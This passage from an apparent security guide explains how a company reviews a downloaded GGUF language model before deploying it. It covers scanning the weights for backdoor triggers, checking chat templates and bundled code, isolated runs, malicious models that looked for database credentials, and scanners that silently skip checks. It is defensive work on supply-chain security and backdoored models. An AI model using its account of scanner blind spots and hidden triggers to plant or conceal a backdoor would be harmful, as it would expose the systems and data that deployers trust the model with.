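The tools used to inspect a model also need inspection. The PyPI release of *ggufdoctor* had no provenance attestation. KIberblick hadn't tested Düzgün's scanner, gguf-radar, and recommends reading its code and running it in isolation.

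The reviewer finds nothing serious in the remaining steps. The custom tokenizer is 140 lines of ordinary text-handling code. In a test on 1,000 old letters, it produces the same tokens as the tokenizer inside the GGUF file. The current llama.cpp build has no open advisories, and the isolated run shows no unexpected activity. Four of the 300 pairs of answers differ in substance, but the mistakes are ordinary, and the full-precision model made two of them. The weight scan finds no working trigger.

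### A light review or a full one

Steps 1 to 5 are enough for an internal experiment if the engineer uses invented letters on a machine with no stored passwords or network connection. They take three hours instead of the full 26, or 90 minutes if the experiment doesn't need the custom tokenizer. The engineer should set a date for deleting the model and use a llama.cpp build that the company has already approved.

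Isolation doesn't protect someone who copies an answer to another computer, so users must not run commands that an experimental model prints.

A server with credentials needs the full review because one missed payload could expose everything the server can reach. According to ThreatRoundup, the second malicious model in the ARTEX campaign looked for the settings of Postgres and Redis databases. The insurer can reduce this risk by moving the database password to a separate program that sends the model only the text of each letter. Most damage occurs when a successful experiment moves to a real server without anyone completing steps 6 to 10.

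### What triggers a new review

A change in the publisher's repository doesn't affect the insurer's saved copy, so there is no emergency, but the team should find out why the repository changed. If the team wants the new version, it compares the two manifests and reviews every changed file. It repeats steps 7 to 9 if the weights are new, while a changed template usually needs only step 4 and a short isolated run.

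The approved copy needs another look if any of these things happen:

- Hugging Face disables the repository, or someone reports a problem with the model it was based on.
- An advisory affects llama.cpp, or the team upgrades it.
- The team changes the quantisation, compiler or hardware.
- The assistant gets a new tool, credential or type of data.
- A scanner gains a check that it lacked at the time of approval.

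Rescanning saved copies takes little effort and can reveal old mistakes, such as a Mir2k file that a team approved while its template was still clean.

### Checklist and conclusion

| Check | Isolated experiment | System with credentials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace the publisher and read the licence | Yes | Yes |
| Save one commit, hash every file and verify any signature | Yes | Yes |
| Look for pickles and surplus bytes | Yes | Yes |
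| Compare, read or replace every chat template | Yes | Yes |
| Search for `auto_map` and read bundled code | Yes, or delete the code | Yes |
| Check the serving library | Use an approved build | Yes |
| Record an isolated run that includes real questions | No | Yes |
| Compare full-precision and quantised answers | No | Yes |
| Scan the weights | No | Yes |
| Explain every alert and list every unfinished check | Yes | Yes |
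| Restrict network access and remove unnecessary secrets | No network or secrets at all | Yes |
| Load only files with the reviewer's signature | No | Yes |
| Name the person responsible and set an expiry date | 30 days | 6 months |

The written conclusion should distinguish a check that found nothing from one that never ran. Scanner labels can hide this difference. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Protect AI's scanner showed "No issue" for a format it didn't support. Hugging Face says that a file without a malware badge may still be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed. *ggufdoctor* is clearer because it labels its result "partial" if any check couldn't run.

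For the claims model, the reviewer could write:

> From 1 to 4 December 2026, the reviewer examined the files in the attached manifest. The static checks produced one alert, about the chat template, and its cause was harmless (see attachment). The model made no unexpected connections in one isolated run with 300 questions. The weight scan found no working trigger, but it can detect only some kinds of backdoor. The publisher has not released the training data or training code, so nobody at the company has examined them. These results do not prove that the model is safe. The claims team may use this copy to summarise letters on the named server, without tools or internet access, until 4 June 2027 or until an event on the review list occurs.
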